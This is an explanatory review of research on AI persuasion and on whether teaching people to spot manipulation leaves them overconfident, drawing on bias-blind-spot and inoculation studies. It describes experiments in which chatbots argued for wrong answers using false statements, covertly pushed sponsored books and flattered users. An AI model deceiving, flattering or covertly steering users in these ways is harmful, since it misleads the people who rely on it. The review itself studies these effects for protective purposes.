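# Does Teaching People to Spot AI Manipulation Make Them Overconfident in Their Own Resistance?

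## What resistance, recognition and overconfidence mean here

Awareness interventions are warnings, lessons, games and exercises meant to protect people from manipulation by making them aware of it. Banks warn customers about fraudulent calls, employers send their staff fake scam emails to see who clicks, and psychologists have designed games that teach the tricks behind false news. Researchers have recently begun to adapt these tools to artificial intelligence (AI), for instance by telling people that a chatbot may have been instructed to persuade them, or by offering a short course on how such systems work.

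People are taught how manipulation works in the hope that they will become harder to manipulate, but they may mostly feel harder to manipulate. Someone whose resistance improves slightly while their confidence rises a lot may talk to a persuasive system for longer, check less of what it says, and end up worse off than before the training. Distinguishing these outcomes requires several measurements, and most experiments make only some of them.

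### How strongly conversational AI sways people

Chatbots run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) demonstrated chatbots' influence in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. In one of their experiments, 420 students answered 30 reasoning questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Some of the students then discussed five of the questions with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The last conversation was always about the correct answer the student had been most confident in, at 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for a wrong one.

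One group's assistant had also been wrong in all four earlier conversations, though nobody told these students. It still talked 48% of them out of their correct answer. An assistant that had been right four times persuaded 38%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A bare message stating the wrong answer, with no conversation, persuaded fewer than one student in five. Students had been told that the advisor might be wrong and asked to think critically. Seeing the right answer after every conversation did help, reducing the always-wrong assistant's success rate to 21%.

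A shopping experiment had similar results. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a title to receive. Among participants who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% picked one, about what chance would produce. Among those who used a chatbot instructed to push sponsored titles, 61.2% picked one, and only 22.3% noticed any steering.

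AI also changes political opinions, though by less. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters who were paid to prepare and could win cash prizes. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, the debaters shifted people by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than that. AI can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Some of the influence lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36 to 42% of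 the original change of opinion remained after a month.

All of these participants received money or course credit for taking part in the conversation. Outside a survey, most people can close the window, and the petition researchers doubt that it would be easy to get people to engage this much at scale. The choices also had low stakes, since nobody changed a medical treatment or emptied a savings account. On the other hand, OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5, and there is no obvious reason to expect its successors to be less persuasive.

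### Manipulation and honest persuasion

Much of this influence may be legitimate. Influence is manipulation when it works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them good reasons. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Rational persuasion gives a person relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves them free to weigh these, while manipulation bypasses or weakens their ability to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They argue that even a failed attempt at manipulation wrongs the person, because it disrespects their ability to deliberate, but that a harmful outcome follows only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for them.

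The always-wrong assistant was a manipulator by this standard. Jones and colleagues found false statements in 94% of conversations where an AI model argued for a wrong answer, compared with 7% where it argued for a right one. The bookselling chatbot also qualifies, since it posed as a helpful guide while promoting books the experimenters had picked at random.

The contest with the debaters is harder to classify. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human reply length and typing speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. Supplying true and relevant information is close to the textbook case of honest persuasion, but the information often isn't true and relevant. In the 2025 experiments on political opinion, Hackenburg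 and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A single conversation can therefore contain both good and bad reasons, and the total shift in opinion does not separate their effects.

There is only weak evidence that the familiar signs of manipulation identify the dangerous conversations. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In the conversations about public policy, they counted eight kinds of manipulative cue, such as appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. A model explicitly instructed to use such cues did so in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for a model given only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. Yet on public policy the two did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour, and the frequency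 of cues did not consistently predict success. The cues may therefore not be what persuades people, which is a concern for any course designed around spotting them.

Flattery is a possible exception. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when the user is wrong. Across Jones and colleagues' experiments, an AI model's odds of winning over someone who disagreed with it were about one and a half times as high in conversations that contained flattery. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may partly be a sign that the person was already starting to agree.

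### The kinds of awareness intervention

The lightest awareness intervention is a label on the content or the system, such as the word "Sponsored" that Salvi and colleagues placed beside promoted books in one version of their shop. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compares a plain notice that the user is talking to an AI with more detailed labels that describe sycophantic behaviour and its effects.

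A forewarning comes before the attempt and tells people what to expect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told Americans who were about to discuss politics with a chatbot that such systems can have motives beyond accuracy and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning roughly halved how much the conversation changed their attitudes.

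A technique lesson goes further and names the methods. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) briefed some participants on "dark patterns" in AI conversation, such as sycophancy and a bias towards particular brands, before the conversation began. Games have the player use the methods instead of reading about them. In *Bad News*, a well-known example, the player plays a producer of misinformation. These lessons and games usually draw on inoculation theory, also called prebunking. As with a vaccine, people receive a weakened dose of manipulation, along with a warning, to build resistance before the real attempt.

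AI literacy courses teach people how the technology works and let them draw their own conclusions about its influence. In the tutorial from *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), people play the part of a language model and go through the stages of its training, from predicting the next word to learning which answers human raters prefer.

The most realistic intervention is a simulated attack. An employer sends staff a harmless phishing email, which pretends to come from a trustworthy sender to get a password or a click, and then tells those who fell for it that it was a test. The AI equivalent would be a chatbot that tries to mislead a trainee and then reveals what it did.

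Some people get this sort of exposure as part of their work. A red-teamer probes an AI system to find harmful behaviour, and an overseer judges, approves or monitors what an AI system does. Both may see far more manipulative output than the public, and they could reasonably come to think that it no longer works on them, whether or not that is true.

### What an intervention can change

Susceptibility is how far an attempt at influence changes what people believe, choose or do, and resistance is its opposite. Measuring either requires a comparison. Of the readers who used the chatbot, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, but some would have chosen one anyway, so the chatbot's effect is better measured by the difference of about 39 percentage points from readers who used the search page. The result also depends on which kind of change researchers measure. Hackenburg and colleagues compared different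 models and persuasion strategies in their petition experiments and found no correlation between how much each one changed people's attitudes and how many signatures it produced. Training that makes people's opinions harder to change might therefore do little to protect their behaviour from influence.

Recognition is noticing or naming a manipulative attempt. Recognition and resistance can each occur without the other, although most courses teach recognition as a step towards resistance. When Salvi and colleagues warned shoppers and labelled the promoted books, shoppers' accuracy in identifying those books rose from 17.9% to 35.1%, while the share who chose one fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that people readily detected an AI tailoring its arguments to their personal details, but that their rankings of the options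 still shifted.

People can also become more resistant to manipulation without recognising it more often. In an experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 80% of the 150 participants never flagged a manipulative turn. Yet one type of alert, shown during the conversation, cut the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%, without a matching rise in flagging. The sample was small, but the result is enough to rule out using a quiz on manipulation techniques to measure resistance.

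Discernment is telling manipulative or false messages from honest or true ones, rather than doubting all of them. It matters because chatbots can also persuade people of true things, and have talked some people out of conspiracy theories. A person who learned to resist every argument would lose that benefit. Researchers can look for discernment in what people do as well as in what they flag. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from all their experiments and found that AI models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood, a small difference. The difference depended heavily on how sure people had been beforehand. It was about 1 point among those with 50% confidence in their answer and about 17 points among those with 90% confidence.

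Confidence in one's own resistance is a person's estimate of how well they will withstand manipulation. Its most useful form is a forecast that can be checked, such as how many of ten similar attempts will work on them. Experiments on persuasive AI often measure something related instead. Jones and colleagues recorded how sure students were of each answer, and students were harder to sway when they were surer. They also gave a questionnaire on traits associated with being easy to persuade. Salvi and colleagues asked shoppers how confident they were that the chosen book would suit them. Fan and colleagues had people rate their own AI literacy on a ten-item scale that touches on persuasion, and found higher ratings among those who had taken the tutorial. A person could score high or low on any of these measures regardless of how well they expect to resist manipulation.

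*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* conjectures that broad warnings may fail because people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. No one seems to have run an experiment yet that asks people to predict their own susceptibility to a persuasive AI and then checks the prediction.

There are reasons to expect such forecasts to be too optimistic. People tend to see bias in others more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. One proposed cause is the introspection illusion, the mistaken belief that looking inward reveals what caused one's judgements. Still, some people who think they are harder to influence than others are right, so calling someone overconfident requires knowing how well that person actually resists influence.

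### The calibration gap

The calibration gap supplies that comparison. It is the rate at which people give way to manipulation minus the rate they predicted for themselves:

gap = actual rate − predicted rate

A positive gap is overconfidence, and a negative gap means that people are more resistant than they think.

In an invented example, a group of people predict before training that they will give way to 25% of manipulative attempts, but they give way to 40%, a gap of 15 points. After training, they predict 15% and give way to 36%, a gap of 21 points. The training worked, since they gave way less often, but it also made them more overconfident, because their predicted rate fell by 10 points and their actual rate by only 4.

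| Invented case | Predicted rate | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 40% | 15 points |
| After training that protects a little and reassures a lot | 15% | 36% | 21 points |
| After training that only humbles | 38% | 40% | 2 points |

The change in the gap equals the change in the actual rate minus the change in the predicted rate. In the second row, the actual rate fell by 4 points and the predicted rate by 10, so the gap grew by 6. Overconfidence increases whenever the predicted rate falls by more than the actual rate. A rise in confidence after training is not evidence of overconfidence by itself, because the extra confidence would have been justified if the actual rate had also fallen by 10 points.

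The last row shows the reverse case. These people have learned that they are easy to fool, and their forecast of 38% is nearly right, but they give way exactly as often as before. A researcher would call this training a great success if they looked only at the gap, and a failure if they looked only at the actual rate. Calling it a failure might be too harsh, since people who know their weakness could ask a colleague to check an important decision or avoid the conversation altogether. A test that puts everyone through the same conversations gives them no chance to take these precautions.

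Overconfidence can do harm by leading people into more encounters with manipulative systems. Suppose the people in the second row would have had 100 such encounters without the course. At the old rate of 40%, they would have given way 40 times. At the new rate of 36%, they would give way 36 times if nothing else changed. But if feeling safe led them into 112 encounters, they would give way about 40 times and the benefit would be gone. Nobody knows whether trained people behave like this with AI, but the example shows that a small change in behaviour would be enough to cancel a modest gain in resistance.

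A group's gap is also an average, so it can hide individual errors. If half the group overestimate their resistance by 20 points and the other half underestimate it by 20, the gap is zero even though nobody is well calibrated. The gap is meaningful only if the forecast and the outcome concern the same people and the same kind of attempt, which constrains how a trial can be designed.

### Measuring discernment

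Researchers use signal detection theory to measure how people respond to honest messages, which the calibration gap doesn't capture. People see a mixture of manipulative and honest messages and flag the ones that seem manipulative. Flagging a manipulative message is a hit, and flagging an honest one is a false alarm.

The theory assumes that every message produces some degree of suspicion. Manipulative messages produce more of it on average, but the two kinds overlap, each spread along a bell curve of the same width. The person flags whatever rises above some threshold. Two numbers then describe the performance:

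d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, higher proportions become positive and lower ones negative. The first number, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves and measures discernment. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell the two kinds of message apart. The second, c, gives the position of the threshold and measures response bias, which is how readily the person calls messages manipulative, whether or not they are. It is positive when the person is reluctant to flag messages and negative when they flag them readily.

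For example, someone who flags 60% of manipulative messages and 20% of honest ones (z values of 0.2533 and −0.8416) has a d′ of 1.095 and a c of 0.29. After a course, the same person flags 75% of manipulative messages and 34% of honest ones (z values of 0.6745 and −0.4125). Their d′ is now 1.087, practically unchanged, but their c has fallen to −0.13, so they catch more manipulation only because they flag both kinds of message more readily.

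Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. If 100 out of 1,000 messages are manipulative, the course leads people to catch 15 more of them (75 instead of 60) but also to suspect 126 more honest messages (306 instead of 180). That may be worthwhile for someone guarding a company's bank account, but it may well not be for someone who relies on a chatbot for medical information.

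It is hard to calculate d′ for people who hardly ever flag anything, like most participants in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment. A rate of 0% has a z value of minus infinity, so researchers must first either adjust the raw counts slightly or pool many people's answers.

Measuring d′ also requires a test that includes honest messages. Orchinik and Rand tested their warning only with chatbots instructed to persuade, and they leave to future work whether it makes people more discerning or only more sceptical. In a course where every example is manipulative, a trainee can get a perfect score by suspecting everything. A trainee who takes that score as a measure of skill may become confident that they can tell manipulative messages from honest ones, which the course never tested.

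## Why people think they are harder to influence than others

Many people believe they resist influence better than others do, even without training. Psychologists have mostly studied this belief by asking people to compare themselves with others, for example by rating how prone they and the average person are to a bias. None of the experiments in this section had people predict how often they would give in to manipulation, but the results suggest why such predictions might be wrong.

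### The bias blind spot

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, including the self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for successes and blame failures on circumstances. On a nine-point scale, the students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each tendency. They gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. Stanford students may well reason better than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 students in the following year's class to compare themselves with their classmates instead. These students gave themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85, a smaller difference.

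The second survey also covered procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. People can hardly overlook these failings in themselves, since they feel the dread or miss the deadline. The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these, though the difference could be due to chance. In a third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport were asked about a wider range of biases. They rated themselves about half a point better than others on biases that people seldom notice in themselves, and almost no better on biases that people do notice. However, the unnoticed biases also tended to be more embarrassing, so the researchers could not tell which difference explained the gap.

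Their next experiment resembled a small awareness intervention. Ninety-one students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. All 91 then read that 70 to 80% of people rate themselves this way, and said how an objective measure would compare with their own ratings. Of the 79, only 24% expected the measure to be less flattering, while 63% thought their ratings were accurate and 13% thought they had been too modest.

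In the final experiment, 20 pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence. The researchers told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the pairs, the student with the better score thought more highly of the test. On a seven-point scale, the 30 students in these pairs rated the influence of their partner's score on their partner's opinion of the test at 4.30 on average, and the influence of their own score on their own opinion at 3.57. When the researchers asked instead about a "self-protective" tendency, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

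These samples were small, but the main result has held up. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of the studies with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States, after publicly registering their plans. The blind spot was about one standard deviation, slightly larger than in the original. In the largest sample, only 18% of people admitted that their flattering self-ratings might be biased. The Hong Kong students had already learned about biases in judgement in their studies, but they still showed a blind spot. Unlike in the original, people also claimed to have fewer ordinary shortcomings than others, such as procrastination, though the difference was only about a third of a standard deviation.

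Other researchers have found the blind spot for more than 50 biases, according to APS Observer's *Teaching*, which summarises a 2023 review by Emily Pronin and Lori Hazel. There is little doubt that people give these answers, but it is less certain why they do and whether the answers are wrong.

### The introspection illusion

Pronin (2009) argues in *The Introspection Illusion* that people look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts and motives. Most biases work outside awareness, so they find nothing and conclude that they judged fairly. They cannot examine other people's thoughts, so they judge others by their behaviour. Pronin gives the example of doctors who accept gifts from drug companies. The gifts affect what doctors prescribe, but most doctors are convinced that they are immune, presumably because they look inward and find only a wish to do their best for the patient.

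Psychologists had known for decades that people can misread the causes of their own opinions. In an experiment from the 1970s that Pronin describes, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students an interview in which an instructor with a foreign accent was either warm or cold. Students who saw the warm version found the accent more pleasant. They did not realise that the instructor's manner had affected their opinion of the accent, and even claimed that the accent had made them like or dislike the instructor.

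Later experiments tested whether people treat their feelings as evidence of bias. In one by Pronin and colleagues, students at a selective American university read about a plan to mark down applicants from the north-east. The plan irritated students from that region, and they took their irritation as a sign that they might be biased. The experimenter told some of them that the purple paper used for the survey had been annoying people. These students rated themselves as less biased than north-eastern students who had not heard the remark, apparently because they blamed the paper for their irritation. People would find even less sign of bias in their feelings if the manipulation caused no discomfort, as is usually the case with flattery.

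In another experiment, Californian students voted on ballot proposals, such as raising the maximum cargo size at the Port of Los Angeles, that researchers had randomly attributed to the Democrats or the Republicans. The party label strongly affected how the students voted, but they thought it had affected them less than observers thought it had. Students who had consciously thought about their party's position were more willing to admit its influence.

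Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, examined what evidence people use when they look for bias. In one experiment, they told everyone who took a test of social intelligence that they had done badly, and asked them to think aloud about whether the test was valid. Observers saw each person's score and verdict, and half of the observers also heard a recording of the person's thoughts. The more harshly someone judged the test, the more biased observers thought they were (a correlation of 0.48). Test-takers' ratings of their own bias were only weakly correlated with their harshness (0.17, which could be chance). Hearing the recordings made no difference to the observers' ratings, although most of them believed the recordings were genuine.

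People seem to define bias differently for themselves than for others. Pronin and Kugler asked students what it would mean to be biased at a roulette table where red had come up four times in a row. The students could choose a thought, that black must be due, or an action, placing a large bet on black. When the question was about themselves, 68% chose the thought, compared with 42% when it was about someone called Linda.

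A related explanation is naive realism, the belief that one sees the world as it is. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) traces the blind spot partly to the fact that other people's judgements sometimes differ from one's own. People who believe they see the world as it is need a reason why others disagree, and bias is an easy explanation. If that is right, someone misled by a chatbot would experience the new belief as a fact, and might think that anyone who questioned it had been manipulated.

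### Teaching people about the illusion

Because of the introspection illusion, awareness interventions, such as a course that teaches people to check whether a chatbot is manipulating them, could make people overconfident. If successful manipulation leaves no trace they can detect, they will find nothing whenever they check, and may feel safer each time. Pronin makes a similar argument about an employer who searches his conscience for sexism, finds only egalitarian motives and becomes surer that he is fair. Pronin also cites an experiment by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen in which people who were especially confident in their own objectivity were also especially likely to discriminate against women applying to be chief of police. But none of these researchers measured whether checking for manipulation makes people more confident that they can resist it, so the argument about AI remains a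 conjecture.

Pronin and Kugler tried teaching people about the illusion itself. Students read a short article, supposedly from the journal *Science*, that described experiments on unconscious influence and explained why introspection doesn't reveal it. A control group read an unrelated article. In what they believed was a separate study, both groups then rated how prone they were to various biases compared with their classmates. The control group claimed to be less biased than their classmates, as people usually do, but the students who had read about unconscious influence did not.

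This is encouraging, because simply describing a bias had not persuaded most people in the 2002 experiments that it applied to them. But the article changed how people rated themselves, and Pronin reports no test of whether it made their judgements less biased. The readers may have been like the invented trainees who learned they were easy to fool and then gave in as often as before. Some may also have given the answer the article clearly recommended, although presenting the ratings as a separate study should have reduced this.

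Even then, the article could help if it led readers to take precautions. Pronin points out that some teachers mark papers without seeing the names, and that orchestras audition musicians behind a curtain. These work even if the people judging never notice their own bias. Similarly, someone who accepted that a persuasive chatbot could influence them without their noticing might always check its claims against other sources, not only when something felt wrong.

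### People with a large blind spot

People differ in how much less biased they think they are than others. In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) developed a questionnaire to measure this. They asked 172 online workers to rate themselves and the average American from 1 to 7 on each of 27 described biases. A person's score was their average rating of the average American minus their average rating of themselves. The researchers then removed items that repeated a bias or agreed poorly with the rest, leaving 14. When 83 of the workers answered these again eight days later, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.80, so the questionnaire seems to measure something fairly stable. Among another 661 people, the average score was 1.48, and only one person clearly rated themselves as more biased than the average American.

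Scopelliti and colleagues gave 100 people six decision-making tests and found no relation between the blind spot and performance on any of them. If people with high blind spot scores really were less biased, they would probably have done better. One test measured how well people's confidence in their general knowledge matched their accuracy, so a large blind spot did not go with general overconfidence, although a sample of 100 could easily miss a weak relation.

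The evidence on how intelligence relates to the bias blind spot is mixed. In Scopelliti and colleagues' samples, people with larger blind spots did slightly worse on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer (a correlation of −0.23) and reported slightly lower mathematics scores on the SAT, an American college admission test (−0.13). *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) had instead reported larger blind spots in people who scored higher on ability tests and questionnaires about careful thinking. Yet people with larger blind spots in that study were generally no less biased when the researchers tested them.

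Scopelliti and colleagues asked mostly about social biases and West and colleagues about errors of reasoning, but that does not seem to explain the disagreement. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) gave 653 people items from Scopelliti and colleagues' questionnaire and a short ability test. People who scored higher on the test had slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.20), and the correlation was the same when they asked 404 people about a different set of biases. In the first experiment, the higher scorers rated themselves as less biased, while in the second they rated other people as more biased. Only the first belief would make someone overconfident in their own resistance. Intelligence doesn't appear to protect people from the blind spot, and expertise may not either, since forensic experts also see less bias in their own work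 than in that of other experts.

Scopelliti and colleagues also looked at how people use advice. They asked 178 people to estimate the weights of 30 household objects from pictures, then revise each estimate after seeing another person's. People with a fairly small blind spot (one standard deviation below average) moved about 22% of the way towards the other person's estimate, while those with a fairly large one (one standard deviation above) moved about 16%. Ignoring a second opinion usually makes estimates worse, but it would offer some protection against a manipulative adviser. Because all the advice was honest, the experiment cannot show whether people with a large blind spot are better or worse at telling good advice from bad.

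In their last experiment, half of 297 people read a short training text about the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character and overlook their situation. The text gave examples and told readers to remember how much situations matter. The other half read an article about trust. Everyone then answered nine questions designed to elicit the error. The training reduced errors overall, but it helped people less the larger their blind spot was, and the benefit was not statistically significant for people with blind spot scores above 2.55. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that people who consider themselves relatively immune to bias are less likely to correct for it, even after being taught how.

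Their regression results suggest a different explanation. Among people who had read the article about trust, each additional point of blind spot went with about 14% fewer errors. Trained people made about the same number of errors whatever their blind spot. People with a large blind spot seem to have gained less from the training because they made fewer errors to begin with. People who thought they were less prone than others to this particular bias may therefore have been partly right. A score of 2.55 is also more than one standard deviation above the average in the earlier samples, so the experiment probably had too few people with scores that high to detect a modest benefit among them.

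### The third-person effect

Communication researchers have also found that people tend to think the media influence others more than themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the "third-person effect" in 1983. *Understanding the Third-Person Perception* (Sun, Pan and Shen, 2008) pooled about a hundred studies and put the average difference between perceived influence on others and on oneself at roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation. The difference tends to be larger for messages that people consider undesirable.

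Few people would want to be swayed by a manipulative chatbot, so the third-person effect may well extend to AI. The researchers behind the sycophancy labels suspected something similar when they tried to explain why their warnings had so little influence. Someone who thinks such systems are mainly a danger to other people could support putting a warning on every chatbot and still ignore it. But research on the third-person effect has the same limitation as research on the blind spot. Researchers typically ask people to estimate how much a message would influence them and others, but don't measure how much it actually influences either.

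### How much of the difference is error

When people rate themselves as harder to influence than others, that difference does not show that any particular person has misjudged their own resistance. Suppose someone expects to give in to 40% of manipulative attempts and expects others to give in to 60%, when everyone actually gives in to 40%. This person sees a 20-point difference that doesn't exist, but their calibration gap is zero because they predicted their own rate correctly and underestimated only other people's resistance.

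A group result can sometimes show that at least a certain number of people are wrong without showing which ones. Pronin and colleagues reasoned that only half of their 91 students, or about 46, could really be better than average. But 79 rated themselves that way, and after reading about the better-than-average effect, 60 of those 79 insisted that their ratings had been accurate or too modest. By that reasoning, at least 14 of the 60 were wrong.

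Mandel and colleagues also compared the blind spot with people's actual performance on six biases. People who claimed a larger advantage on the halo effect, in which one good quality improves a person's whole judgement of someone, did show less of that bias. For the other five biases, the claimed advantage had no detectable relation to how biased people were. People who claim to be less biased than others therefore usually do not know this reliably, though some will be right by luck.

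Part of the difference between how people rate themselves and others may come from how researchers word the question. A typical item states that psychologists have found a tendency in people, then asks how strongly the average person shows it. Mandel and colleagues argue that a cooperative participant will more or less repeat what they have just read. Because the statement is about people in general, participants are free to answer differently about themselves. In their first experiment, 74% of participants rated others above the middle of the scale on average, while only 50% rated themselves above it. Self-ratings also varied more than ratings of others. Mandel and colleagues consider this explanation better supported than the introspection illusion.

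That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a real blind spot would produce much the same pattern. If people believe that others are more biased, more of them will place others above the middle of the scale. Self-ratings should also vary more, because they describe hundreds of different people, while the ratings of others all describe the same average person. A better test would be to change the wording and check whether the difference disappears. Pronin and colleagues changed it slightly between their first two surveys, from a claim about "people" to one about "some people". The difference shrank by almost half, but they had also changed the comparison from the average American to classmates, so the wording may not have been the cause.

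The students in the first survey also rated one of their parents as less biased than the average American, and about as biased as themselves on nearly every item. People may therefore be partly contrasting those they know with an abstract average, rather than themselves with everyone else. But if the wording explained the whole difference, the difference should have been about as large for procrastination as for the self-serving bias, and in Chandrashekar and colleagues' replication it was much smaller for procrastination. The wording may well inflate the blind spot, but it probably does not create all of it.

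Mandel and colleagues' second experiment gave less support to the introspection illusion. Pronin and Kugler had found that people rely more on introspection when judging themselves and more on general behaviour when judging others. Mandel and colleagues' participants said they relied more on behaviour in both cases, though the preference was somewhat weaker when they judged themselves. Differences in reported strategy accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the blind spot. However, these participants were reporting how they had reached their judgements, which people are bad at if the illusion is real. The experiment with the purple paper avoids this problem because it changed how people interpreted their feelings instead of asking them to explain their reasoning.

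The most direct way to tell whether people misjudge themselves or others is to compare forecasts with outcomes, as researchers have done for the planning fallacy. In experiments by Roger Buehler and colleagues that Pronin describes, students predicted when they and other students would finish work such as an honours thesis. They were too optimistic about themselves and more accurate about others, so at least in this case the error lay mainly in how they saw themselves. They had been thinking about their good intentions and neglecting their record. Their forecasts improved when the researchers told them to think about how earlier projects had gone.

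## Teaching manipulation techniques: better judgement or more suspicion

Training could reduce overconfidence by making people as resistant as they already think they are. Inoculation is the best-known attempt to do this, and technology companies have shown inoculation videos to millions of people. Psychologists broadly agree that inoculation makes people rate false news as less reliable, but disagree about whether it makes them better at telling false news from true or only more suspicious of both.

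### From single arguments to techniques

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. Fransen (2023) describes the first study, which McGuire published with Papageorgis in 1961. People who had read weakened arguments against a belief they held resisted a later, stronger attack better than people who had read supporting arguments or nothing. McGuire mostly studied beliefs that people had rarely heard questioned, such as the value of regular medical check-ups. People hold such beliefs confidently but have never had to defend them.

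According to the theory, inoculation works in two steps. In the first, called threat, people learn that someone will try to change their mind, which motivates them to prepare. In the second, called refutation, they see a weak version of the argument and an explanation of what is wrong with it, which gives them an answer when they meet the full-strength version.

McGuire (1961) also considered attacks that use arguments people have not seen before. A refutation cannot answer these directly, so McGuire expected it to help mainly by prompting people to look for reasons for their belief. Nobody can refute every false claim in advance, so modern researchers need training that carries over to new arguments. They have moved from refuting single arguments to teaching people about techniques that recur in many claims, such as scapegoating. Learning about a technique might protect people even from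 claims that no one has made yet.

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) describes the game *Bad News*, in which players spread false news and try to gain followers without losing their credibility. The game takes about 15 minutes and teaches six techniques. To win, players must impersonate people, use emotional language, set groups against each other, spread conspiracy theories, discredit opponents and troll. *Go Viral!*, a similar five-minute game about COVID-19, covers fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories.

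Videos are quicker still. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five, each about 90 seconds long, for *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). They cover emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. Each video warns viewers that others may try to mislead them, explains the technique, and illustrates it with a harmless, funny example, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

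### Spotting a technique and judging the truth

Roozenbeek and colleagues tested the videos on 5,416 Americans, who watched either one of them or an unrelated video and then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post had two versions with similar content, only one of which used the technique, and each person saw one version at random. The videos improved people's recognition of the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. They had smaller effects on how well people's trust (0.10 to 0.32) and willingness to share (0.10 to 0.22) distinguished the two versions, and some of these smaller effects could be due to chance. The researchers also asked how confident people were in spotting the techniques, but not how often they expected manipulation to work on them.

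The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, some viewers answered one question about which technique a headline used. One headline presented better schools and less crime as the only two options. These viewers did slightly better than a matched group who had not seen the videos. Across 22,632 answers, the effect was just below the smallest size the researchers had decided in advance would be worthwhile. It amounts to a difference of at most about 4.5 percentage points in correct answers.

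All of these tests measure whether people notice a technique or react differently to a post that uses it, not whether they can tell what is true. The manipulative posts were not necessarily false, and a true story can also use emotional language.

*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) tested the two abilities separately in five studies with 7,286 people. The studies used headlines based on real stories, some true and some false, and varied whether each headline was emotionally manipulative. A video about emotional manipulation helped people recognise it, as in the earlier experiments, but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. It did help when combined with an accuracy prompt, which draws people's attention to whether things are true. The combination worked by making people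 believe true headlines more. The prompt may have kept them from treating emotional language as a sign of falsehood, but the improvement alone does not show this.

People also have to remember to use what they have learned without being prompted. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed 3,832 people either the video about emotional language or an unrelated video while they scrolled through a simulated feed. When the feed contained real tweets, the video had essentially no effect on which ones people liked or shared. It also did not reduce sharing of emotionally manipulative posts in a feed of invented posts that used several techniques. Sharing fell only when every post in the feed came from the set about emotional manipulation, by a modest 0.16 standard deviations.

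The result with real tweets does not necessarily mean the lesson failed. Wang and colleagues measured how emotional those tweets were, not whether they were manipulative, and people have no reason to avoid every tweet that expresses anger or joy. The feed of invented posts is a stronger test because experts wrote its manipulative posts to be clear examples of the technique.

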